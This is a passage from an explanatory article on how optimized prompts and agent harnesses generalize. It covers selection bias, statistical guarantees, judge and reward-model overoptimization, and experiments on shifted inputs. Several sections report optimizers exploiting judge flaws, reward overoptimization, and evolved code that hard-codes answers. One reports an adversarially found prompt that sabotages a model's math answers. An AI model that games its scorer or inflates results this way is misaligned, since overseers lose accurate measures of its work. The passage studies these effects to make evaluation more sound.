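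Choosing a version and forecasting its performance are different problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, points out that a team that only wants the best option does well to use all its data for choosing, because it only needs the right ranking. It needs a correction or fresh cases if it also wants to report the size of the gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 cases that had not been used in selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to detect a gain of 3 points, which would take a few hundred cases.

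### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

The calculations so far describe what happens on average. A team may instead want a margin of error that almost certainly holds for every candidate it tests. For one candidate chosen before the test, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured and true pass rates differ by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of cases. With k candidates, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to a tolerated failure rate δ and solving for ε gives

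ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

For 20 candidates, 100 cases and a 5% failure rate, the margin is 18 points. It is larger than the 8.6-point average gap because it has to hold in 95% of experiments, whatever the true pass rates are and however the candidates' errors are related. The margin grows only with the square root of a logarithm, so testing many more candidates is surprisingly cheap:

| Candidates the guarantee covers | Margin with 100 cases |
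|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points |
| 20 | 18 points |
| 1 million | 30 points |
| Every possible 200-token prompt | 340 points |

The last row is for an optimizer that writes its candidates after looking at the cases. One way to account for this is to use a margin that holds for every prompt the optimizer could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible prompts of 200 tokens, and the margin is 340 points, which is too wide to be useful on a 100-point scale. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 115,000 scored cases.

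### A language model as a prior over prompts

Nearly all of those 10^1000 prompts are gibberish that no optimizer would write. The formula gives each of them an equal share of the failure rate δ, but it works just as well with unequal shares, provided that they add up to no more than δ and don't depend on the cases. If a prompt's share is P·δ, its margin becomes

ε = √( (ln(1/P) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

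A language model can supply P, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Plain, natural instructions get larger shares and narrower margins than long or strange ones. The set of shares is called a prior.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried this on a dataset of online comments labelled as hate speech or not. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and the ProTeGi optimizer, which they set to minimize the guaranteed error rate instead of the measured one. Their prior came from a model given two lines of context saying that a prompt for classifying hate speech would follow. The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a log-probability of −17.4, or about 1 in 36 million. Such a prompt has a margin of about 32 points in the formula above, with 100 cases and a 5% failure rate. A second run that optimized accuracy alone found a 30-word prompt listing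 race, religion and other characteristics. That prompt had a probability of about 1 in 10^36 under the model, which gives a margin of 66 points.

The published bound uses a related formula that is tighter when the measured error is low, and it holds at 90% confidence. For "Is this hate speech?" it guarantees an error rate of at most 46.8%, while the error rate on the test set was 11.2%. The guarantee is technically informative, but it is only slightly better than random guessing, so it would not justify deploying a filter. Madras and colleagues obtained their bounds with 150 to 300 examples, whereas earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues used thousands and came within a few percentage points of the true error. The prompts optimized for the bound with a non-empty context also made fewer test errors than the one optimized for accuracy, but all the confidence intervals overlap.

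The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population as future inputs, that the scores are bounded or at least rarely extreme, and that the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the measured error. Madras and colleagues also tried a prior tuned on prompts from an earlier run on the same task, which meets the last condition only if that run used different examples. The formula assumes the number of examples is fixed in advance, but ProTeGi tests promising prompts on more examples, so the stated 90% is approximate.

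Even where the numbers are too loose to use, the reasoning explains why short, general prompts tend to be safer than long ones full of details from the search set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests a similar idea. One Claude-based agent uses validation scores to search for a good machine-learning method. It then passes a short prompt to a second agent, which has the training data but no validation set, code or record of the search. If the second agent can reproduce the result, the short prompt was enough to convey the gain, and a prompt that short can't encode many chance features of the validation set. The same agents could be made to overfit when given the validation data itself.

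### Reusing a held-out set

The other way to deal with candidates that depend on earlier scores is to limit what the optimizer learns from those scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that even a little reuse of held-out data can produce a misleading score. In its experiment, each row had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows. It picked columns that correlated with the labels in the training rows, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the held-out rows, and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out rows.

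Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. In the terms of an optimization loop, it works like this:

1. The optimizer submits a candidate, and the program computes its average score on the search set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages are close, the program returns the search-set average, which the optimizer already knows. "Close" means within a threshold, 0.04 in the experiment, with some random noise added to it.
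3. If they are further apart, the program returns the held-out average plus noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The optimizer therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out set unless it has overfitted. On the random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. In theory, the number of candidates Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of that set, as long as few of them overfit.

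The proof offers little to a team with a few hundred labelled conversations. With 60 candidates, a 10-point margin, a 5% failure rate and a budget of one, the published theorem requires about 1.3 million held-out cases. If the team fixed the 60 candidates in advance, 389 cases would be enough. Using a new set of 389 cases for each candidate would take about 23,000. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the constants for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires. But for a team that can label new traffic, testing on new cases is often simpler than reusing a held-out set.

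The second argument is easier to apply. If the optimizer receives only yes-or-no answers, its search can take a limited number of paths, and the guarantee can cover all of them. Twenty rounds with one candidate each allow about a million possible candidates, so the margin is 30 points with 100 cases and 9 points with 1,000. If the optimizer receives each score to the nearest percent, the number of possible paths is multiplied by 101 each round, and the margin with 100 cases is 68 points.

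*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance gate called REUSE on this principle. From the evaluation set, the optimizer learns only which candidate, if any, replaced the current version. The gate divides a total failure rate among all the histories that could have led to the current round, so it requires more evidence as the search goes on. With 8 candidates per round and a total failure rate of 5%, each comparison gets a rate of about 0.16% in the first round and less than one in a quadrillion by round 100, after three replacements.

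In tests where a language model adjusted a conventional classifier for 200 rounds, REUSE accepted no harmful changes, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods failed to improve the system. With 2,000 evaluation cases, though, taking the best score each round improved the final system by 7.04 points, against 7.02 for REUSE. This simpler method recovered from its mistakes and overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. The case for REUSE is therefore stronger where even a temporary bad change does harm, such as a week of wrong refunds. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) applies related reasoning to a coding agent's library of skills, and calculates how many validation cases a team needs to limit the harm from any accepted update.

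All of these results concern the average score that a given scorer would assign to new cases from the same population. If September's customers differ from August's, the margin for August doesn't apply to them, however many cases the team had. The guarantees also cover only the estimate of that score, so they can't be used to find errors in the judge. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows the same problem in decisions based on predictive models. Using separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it doesn't remove bias in the model used for the evaluation.

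### When the judge is wrong

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the judge gap using two rewards. The intended reward R(x, y) is how good output y really is for input x, and the proxy reward R̂(x, y) is the score the judge gives it. Averaged over inputs and outputs, R gives a system's true quality J and R̂ gives its measured quality Ĵ. The gap is g = Ĵ − J. For the shop's bot in September, g was 8 points, but optimization caused only the part that exceeds the starting system's g. True quality is an idealization, and the experts whose judgments are used in its place make mistakes too.

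A constant error in the judge's scores doesn't affect the choice between versions. If the judge scores every answer 8 points higher than experts would, it still ranks the answers as they do, so an optimizer that follows it will favor the better versions. The same is true if the judge is lenient on some inputs and strict on others, provided that all candidates face the same inputs and the error doesn't depend on the answer. A constant error does matter if the gate requires a fixed score. With an 8-point error, a bot that experts would score at 77 would pass a gate set at 85. Errors are dangerous when they depend on something the optimizer can change, such as when the judge gives extra points for long replies.

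The damage such an error can do depends partly on how far optimization can move the system. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become, averaged over the new system's outputs. Best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks one, can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, because an answer can be returned only if it is among the n drafts. The divergence therefore can't exceed log n. Wahi cites a tighter limit of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

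If one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge greatly overrates, the phrase will appear in about 1.6% of sets of 16 drafts and 63% of sets of 1,000. Prompt edits have no comparable limit. One added line could make the bot use the phrase in every reply, so restricting the length of edits doesn't limit how much the bot's behaviour changes.

A limit on divergence also limits how much the gap can grow. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, the gap changes by at most M·√(d/2), where d is the divergence. For errors between −10 and +10 points and two drafts, that is about 6 points. With 20 or more drafts, the formula gives no useful limit, because it allows a change of at least 20 points and the range of errors already limits the change to 20.

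Distance alone can't rank systems by danger, either. Wahi's counterexample has three possible answers, all worthless, and a judge that gives the second one full marks:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Divergence from the start | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Starting system | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| System A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
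| System B | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The judge overrates system B more than system A, even though B has barely moved and A has moved about 20 times as far. A's movement was away from the judge's mistake.

Which answers the judge overrates also determines whether some optimization helps before more of it hurts. In Wahi's second calculation, which uses five invented answers, the judge first overrates two poor answers that the starting system rarely gives. As the number of drafts grows, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the worst of the rare answers is chosen more often. When the judge instead overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, quality falls below its starting level. These calculations are exact but use made-up numbers, so they prove that these outcomes are possible but don't show how often they happen.

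In this framework, testing a prompt on new inputs with the same judge can reveal that it was overfitted to the cases used to tune it. That test can miss a prompt that exploits a flaw in the judge to score well on any input. Rescoring the old inputs with a second judge can reveal the exploit but miss the overfitting. A team that wants to rule out both problems needs new inputs and an independent judge, and even then the two judges may share a bias toward long answers.

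### Reward-model curves

The best-known measurements of this effect predate today's prompt optimizers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3-type language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

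The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the returns turn negative. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 drafts the gain is still 1.16, so the decline can be slow. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it successfully at 60,000, so it has predicted results outside the data used to choose it.

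Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n to change the score by the same amount. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare methods, which is consistent with Wahi's counterexample.

Their explanation links the judge gap to the winner's curse. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected share of a high score that is real is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). This is the same fraction as s² / (s² + e²) for the shop's 20 prompts. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look, but it can't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data,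 for which features such as length no longer indicate quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of training data for the proxy. It proves that, in a simplified model, this gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K reaches about log M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase over which √(log M) rises by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

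Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither measured the difference between the gold score and what people want. They changed the answering model's weights or the choice among its answers, but not the prompt. A team that rewrites prompts usually doesn't know its α, β or K, and can find the peak only by having someone other than the judge score the versions along the way.

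## Experiments on optimized prompts and unseen inputs

Optimized prompts usually keep much of their gain on new cases from the same source. Results are mixed on harder inputs or with a different model, and some optimized prompts do worse than an ordinary unoptimized one. Most experiments on this question score answers with fixed rules, so they can measure the selection gap and the shift gap but not the judge gap.

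### New cases from the same source

The developers of GEPA, the optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts with different strengths, tested it on six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues report these held-out scores, in percent:

| Task | Search, validation and held-out cases | Qwen3 8B, before and after | GPT-4.1 Mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: answer questions from several Wikipedia articles | 150, 300, 300 | 42.3, 62.3 | 38.0, 69.0 |
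| HoVer: find the articles needed to check a claim | 150, 300, 300 | 35.3, 52.3 | 46.3, 51.7 |
| PUPA: get help from an outside model without leaking private details | 111, 111, 221 | 80.8, 91.9 | 78.6, 94.5 |
| IFBench: obey exact rules about the form of the answer | 150, 300, 294 | 36.9, 38.6 | 47.8, 52.7 |
| AIME: competition mathematics | 45, 45, 30 (five attempts each) | 27.3, 32.0 | 49.3, 59.3 |
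| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | about 123 each | 48.7, 52.0 | 58.2, 64.1 |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. With 300 held-out cases, a score has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so the gains on HotpotQA are too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gains could be. Qwen3 8B's gain on AIME was seven more correct answers in 150 attempts.

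Part of the gain comes from describing the task more fully. The HotpotQA application searches Wikipedia more than once, and the original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds an instruction to look for documents the first search missed, which helps with almost any question. A team that starts from a careful handwritten prompt would probably gain less this way.

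Agrawal and colleagues also compared each optimizer's held-out score with its best validation score. Research from 2024 had found that worked examples carried over to new cases better than written instructions did. In the GEPA experiments, the gap between the two scores was smaller for instructions, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to newer models being better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output. The AIME validation questions come from 2022 to 2024 and the held-out ones from 2025, so the gap on AIME reflects a change in difficulty as well as luck in which prompt scored best on validation.

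Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six tasks and got a similar average gain for Qwen3 8B, from 51.1% to 62.5%. The starting scores differed from the original ones (47.3% on AIME, for instance, against 27.3%), so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Chen then tried a much simpler method, in which a model writes a prompt after seeing a few random examples. The method tests each prompt on 15 to 50 validation cases and keeps the best one so far, without reading traces or critiquing errors.

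With GPT-4.1 Mini, this simple search matched GEPA's average of 61.1%, using 1,761 runs per task instead of 3,936. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The tie slightly flatters the simple search, because Chen gave it a much larger budget on HoVer after it did badly with a small one. The comparison was also run only once. Still, a good part of GEPA's held-out gain seems to come from trying many prompts and keeping the best one.

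Chen ran a second check on StablePrompt, which trains the prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. Leaving out the training made no significant difference on text classification, but it lowered scores by 1.8 points on a broad general-knowledge exam and by 2.3 points on a set of open-ended writing tasks.

All of these are public benchmarks. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, added five internal datasets from the software company SAP, for tasks such as routing requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about product documentation and extracting fields from delivery notes. They ran TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt based on written critiques, on five models released in 2024. The best score on every dataset went up, but some models got worse on some tasks. Scores hardly changed on tasks the models already did well, such as routing.

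Optimization also changed which model ranked first. The average correlation between the rankings before and after optimization was 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat any optimization run, so some of the change in rankings may be due to chance.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave six optimizers 559 chess puzzles to learn from and tested the resulting prompts on 559 others. They did this three times for each of eight newer, inexpensive models. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which rose from 26.3% to 33.9%. Of the 47 combinations of model and optimizer, 14 showed a statistically significant gain, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

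Four of the eight models did not improve significantly with any optimizer. GPT-5.6 Luna had the worst results. No optimizer raised its average, and one that only adds worked examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. Two other optimizers found no better prompt for Luna in any of their three runs and returned the original, which is what an acceptance gate should do.

### What the optimizers learn from their cases

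If an optimizer learned facts from individual cases, then giving it wrong answers should ruin the prompt. Melcer and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets:

- GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions. The search and validation cases came from a wider pool of similar questions.
- Web of Lies has puzzles about who is lying, with 120 held out. The model must say whether each of three characters tells the truth, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown".
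- Multistep Arithmetic, also with 120 held out, uses made-up mathematical operators.

The optimizer went through 30 search cases per dataset once, in batches of three. In some settings, Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. For GPQA they used the next answer option, for Web of Lies they invented an answer, and for arithmetic they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. They ran 30 trials of each plain setting, in which the optimizer kept every rewritten prompt. They ran 5 trials of each validated setting, in which it wrote three new prompts per batch and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation cases.

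Wrong answers didn't significantly lower the held-out score in any of the twelve comparisons without a judge, or in twelve more where the feedback came from a judge whose own prompt the optimizer had tuned against the wrong answers. In the trials without a judge, leaving the answers out altogether lowered the score on Web of Lies but not on the other two datasets. On GPQA and the arithmetic dataset, asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any cases was enough to beat the starting prompt.

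Melcer and colleagues conclude that optimizers mostly find suitable formats and general habits of reasoning, such as working step by step, not giving up by answering "unknown", or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. The optimizers rarely learn anything from a single question. This would explain why errors in the answer key do so little damage, since an optimizer can still find a suitable format when the key is wrong.

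The evidence is much stronger for the plain trials than for the validated ones. If wrong answers had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), a plain comparison would detect it 79% of the time and a validated one only 12% of the time. Both kinds of comparison could have missed smaller effects. Validated trials were expensive, and even with so few validated trials, the whole set of experiments cost about $42,500 at list prices.

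In one exploratory test, wrong answers in both the validation set and the search set lowered the arithmetic score, but the result was barely significant and was the only significant one of six. The study therefore doesn't show that a team can be careless about the labels it uses to choose between prompts.

Ten passes over the same 30 cases didn't produce overfitting either. Accuracy on those cases was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first, and the optimizer also failed to learn a consistently wrong answer key. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang and colleagues found that scores kept improving over many steps with older models. Melcer and colleagues suspect that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt, which leaves little for later steps to add.

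These results don't contradict the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured. The plain trials never pick a prompt by its score, so a lucky score can't affect which prompt they keep. The validated trials do pick by score. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, checking a single rewrite per batch against the validation set brought no significant improvement over keeping every rewrite, but choosing among five did. The benefit of validation seems to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, which is also how Chen's simple search works.

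One of the best prompts for Web of Lies contained a false rule that the puzzles always have definite answers and that the model must never accept "unknown" too early. Melcer and colleagues traced the rule to a judge that had marked "unknown" as wrong for three characters, although it was right for one of them. The rule still raised the score, because Claude says "unknown" far too often and it is rarely the correct answer in the dataset.

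A held-out set from the same source can't expose such a rule, because "unknown" is just as rare there. On a set where half the puzzles have no solution, the rule would push the model toward a wrong answer on that half.

A prompt's harmful effect on answer format can also generalize to new inputs. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lowered the score without contradicting the task. It used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 to find a prompt that mixes remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the ordinary instructions. On the 2025 problems, this prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the final-answer placeholder instead of filling it in. This error was unrelated to the mathematics, so it carried over to problems GEPA had never seen.

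### Which edits help which tasks

If optimizers mostly change a model's habits of reasoning, the same edit might help one kind of task and hurt another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for this effect in the logs of three optimizers. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from runs of MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and examples. They used GPT-4o to rate every prompt on twelve features and a text search to find stock phrases that edits had inserted.

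For each feature, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after edits that increased the feature with the change after edits that didn't. A plain comparison would be misleading because optimizers don't choose edits at random, so Gong and Wen weighted each edit by P(T) / P(T | X), where T is the type of edit and X is the state of the earlier prompt, such as its length and its room for improvement. If an optimizer nearly always adds warnings to long prompts and seldom to short ones, a warning added to a short prompt counts for more.

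Out of 75 tests, four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

| Edit | Kind of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
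| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The result in the last row is plausible, because a model that has to be brief may skip steps it needs. But these results are associations, and the weights can correct only for factors recorded in the logs. For example, an optimizer may add "make sure to" after a run of failures, in which case the failures led to the phrase rather than the other way around. Optimizers also tend to change several things at once, which makes the effect of any one change hard to isolate.

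The arithmetic result depends mostly on one dataset. Before weighting, the drop was 27.7 points on MultiArith and 1.9 points on GSM8K, another set of word problems. The models also started at 97% on arithmetic, so an edit could lower the score far more than raise it. The evidence for the table's first row is also weak, because Gong and Wen treat word count as a second measure of redundant text, yet longer prompts were associated with gains on sequential tasks. The table is more useful as a list of edits to test than as rules for writing prompts.

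An edit can also improve some results within a task and worsen others. In the chess study, Qwen3.8 27B solved more puzzles overall with its best prompts, but its accuracy on puzzles rated between 1400 and 1600 fell by 0.8 points. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tried telling the optimizer which cases its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. On a task about hearsay evidence, with GPT-4o mini, this cut the number of cases that flipped between right and wrong from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. The result is exploratory because each condition had only five runs, and there was no evidence that accuracy improved. Even so, a team with a regression suite would have fewer old successes to recheck if fewer cases flipped.

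### Harder inputs

One of GEPA's six tasks, IFBench, deliberately tests prompts on a different kind of input from the one used to optimize them. Its held-out cases use 58 constraints on the answer that don't appear in the search or validation cases. GEPA's gain on IFBench was its smallest for both models, at 1.7 points for Qwen3 8B and 4.9 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches of the search lowered Qwen3 8B's score here from 36.9% to 28.2%. Chen's rerun found almost the same drop, from 38.6% to 29.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the same variant raised the score from 47.8% to 56.0%. Neither study tested the merged prompts on held-out cases with familiar constraints, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the new constraints.

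In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed a method for making optimized prompts robust to shifts in the input distribution. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem. Let L(p) be the error of prompt p on the search set and L′(p) its error on a different kind of input. "Prompt distributional overfitting" occurs when optimization lowers L(p) but widens the gap L′(p) − L(p).

This definition also includes some prompts a team would want. If the error falls from 30% to 10% on the search set and from 40% to 30% on the new inputs, the gap doubles even though the prompt has improved on both. Comparing the optimized and unoptimized prompts on the new inputs is more useful for deciding which to ship.

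Fu and colleagues blame prompts that grow longer while their rules grow narrower. For a task of counting objects, a broad rule tells the model to list each item before giving the total. A narrow one tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. They define the inefficiency of a prompt as

I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

where the scope of a rule is the share of inputs it applies to, roughly speaking. A 40-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.9 gets a 4, and a 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 gets a 210. Nobody can easily measure the scope of a rule, and Fu and colleagues never calculate I(p) for a real prompt. Their method, TextReg, steers by rougher signals in three stages:

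1. A language model sorts each critique into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a remark about style, and discards all but the general rules. It also keeps a list of rules it has accepted before, and one that keeps coming back counts as more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the optimizer gets an instruction to shorten or generalize.
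3. The next rewrite has to make the correction the task needs. Among the ways of making it, the optimizer prefers shorter and more general wording.

For the main test, each optimizer worked on puzzles with three objects, in which the model either deduces their order from clues or tracks them through a series of swaps. The test puzzles had five or seven objects. Other prompts, optimized on GSM8K, faced two different sets of arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5 7B ran the prompts during optimization, and four other small models ran the finished ones. The comparison includes REVOLVE, a relative of TextGrad that tracks how answers change between steps, and a fixed "think step by step" prompt that nobody optimized. Two of the four models show how far the results diverge (scores in percent, averaged over four optimization runs):

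| Model | Test set | Unoptimized | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Deduction, 5 objects | 57.0 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| | Deduction, 7 objects | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| | Tracking, 5 objects | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| | Tracking, 7 objects | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| | SVAMP arithmetic | 90.4 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| | MultiArith arithmetic | 97.0 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
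| Llama 3.1 8B | Deduction, 5 objects | 59.7 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| | Deduction, 7 objects | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| | Tracking, 5 objects | 58.8 | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| | Tracking, 7 objects | 48.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 76.6 |
| | SVAMP arithmetic | 85.5 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| | MultiArith arithmetic | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

On Phi-3.5, REVOLVE's prompts scored lower than the unoptimized prompt on all six test sets. On Llama 3.1, TextGrad's and REVOLVE's prompts beat the unoptimized prompt by 11 to 18 points on the tracking puzzles. Across the four models and the four sets of larger puzzles, TextGrad's prompts and the unoptimized prompt both averaged about 53%. TextGrad's prompts scored about 4 points lower than the unoptimized prompt on deduction and about 4 points higher on tracking, so whether optimization helped depended on the puzzle as well as the model.

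TextReg's prompts average 60% on the larger puzzles. Part of that lead comes from making about twice as many calls to the model that writes critiques and prompts. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad use about as many calls as TextReg, by writing eight candidates per step and keeping the most promising, its average rose to 58%, which removed two thirds of TextReg's advantage over it. The same change lowered REVOLVE's average from 55% to 53%.

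TextReg's robustness comes with slightly lower accuracy than TextGrad on familiar puzzles. On held-out tracking puzzles with three objects, TextGrad raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.8%, while TextReg raised it only to 86.0%. A team whose future traffic will look like its search set might reasonably prefer TextGrad.

Prompt length explains only part of the difference. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 on average, and TextReg's to 160. REVOLVE's prompts were the shortest, at 131 tokens, but TextReg's did better on the seven-object puzzles. The experiments support TextReg's procedure more than the formula behind it, because one of the formula's two factors was not measured.

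The four test models are small and date from 2024. Fu and colleagues also tried the finished prompts on the larger Qwen2.5 32B, where TextReg scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than TextGrad on the four sets of larger puzzles. They don't report a score for the unoptimized prompt on this model, so the test can't show whether any of the optimizers helped.

The chess study tested newer models on shifted inputs. Lesort and colleagues took three models that had gained from optimization, gave each its best puzzle prompt, and had them play up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions. Unlike the puzzles, most positions in a real game contain no winning tactic. The optimized prompts didn't significantly improve the average quality of the moves. Stockfish checkmated two of the models less often, in 9 games out of 30 instead of 14 and in 6 instead of 9, but differences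 of that size could easily be chance.

### A different model

Fu and colleagues changed the model and the puzzle difficulty together, so their main table doesn't show how much each affected the scores. In a smaller test, limited to seven-object tracking, they optimized and tested prompts on the same model. On Llama 3 8B, TextGrad's prompts scored 47.6%, compared with 38.0% for the prompts tuned on Qwen2.5 7B and 36.5% for the unoptimized one. On Phi-3.5, REVOLVE's score rose from 87.7% to 90.9%, passing the unoptimized prompt's 89.1%. Some of the losses on harder puzzles may therefore come from moving the prompt to another model rather than from the added difficulty.

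Prompts optimized for one model can also improve another. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimizing on that model directly. On HoVer, they scored 54.7%, compared with 51.7% for the prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini. On LiveBench-Math, they added only 1.1 points.

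Optimized chess prompts transferred less reliably between models. Lesort and colleagues tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the seven other models in the study, and accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. They had picked the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, which may have inflated the results slightly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain in the study, but its prompt made five of the other seven models worse. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that only picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Because a large gain on one model did not predict how a prompt would perform on another, a team that switches models has to test its optimized prompt again against a plain one.

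## Experiments on optimized agent code and unseen tasks

An optimizer that rewrites a whole harness has more ways to raise a score than one that rewrites only prompts. It can hard-code answers that recur in the search set, or call the model twenty times per case instead of once. Either change may also raise the score on held-out cases from the same benchmark, so a good held-out score is less reassuring for evolved code than for an evolved prompt.

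### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for separating such gains from improvements that might carry over to new tasks. It scores four versions of an application on the same search set:

1. the original harness
2. the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses
3. the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled
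4. the evolved harness as the optimizer left it

With S₁ to S₄ standing for the four scores, the parts of the gain are:

- extra compute: T = S₂ − S₁
- remainder: G = S₃ − S₂
- overfitting: O = S₄ − S₃

Adding the parts cancels S₂ and S₃, so they always sum to the full gain, S₄ − S₁.

An AI agent builds the second version by comparing how many model calls or tokens the two harnesses use. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls as the original, the agent might run the original ten times per task and take a majority vote. If the evolved harness uses no more computation than the original, T is zero.

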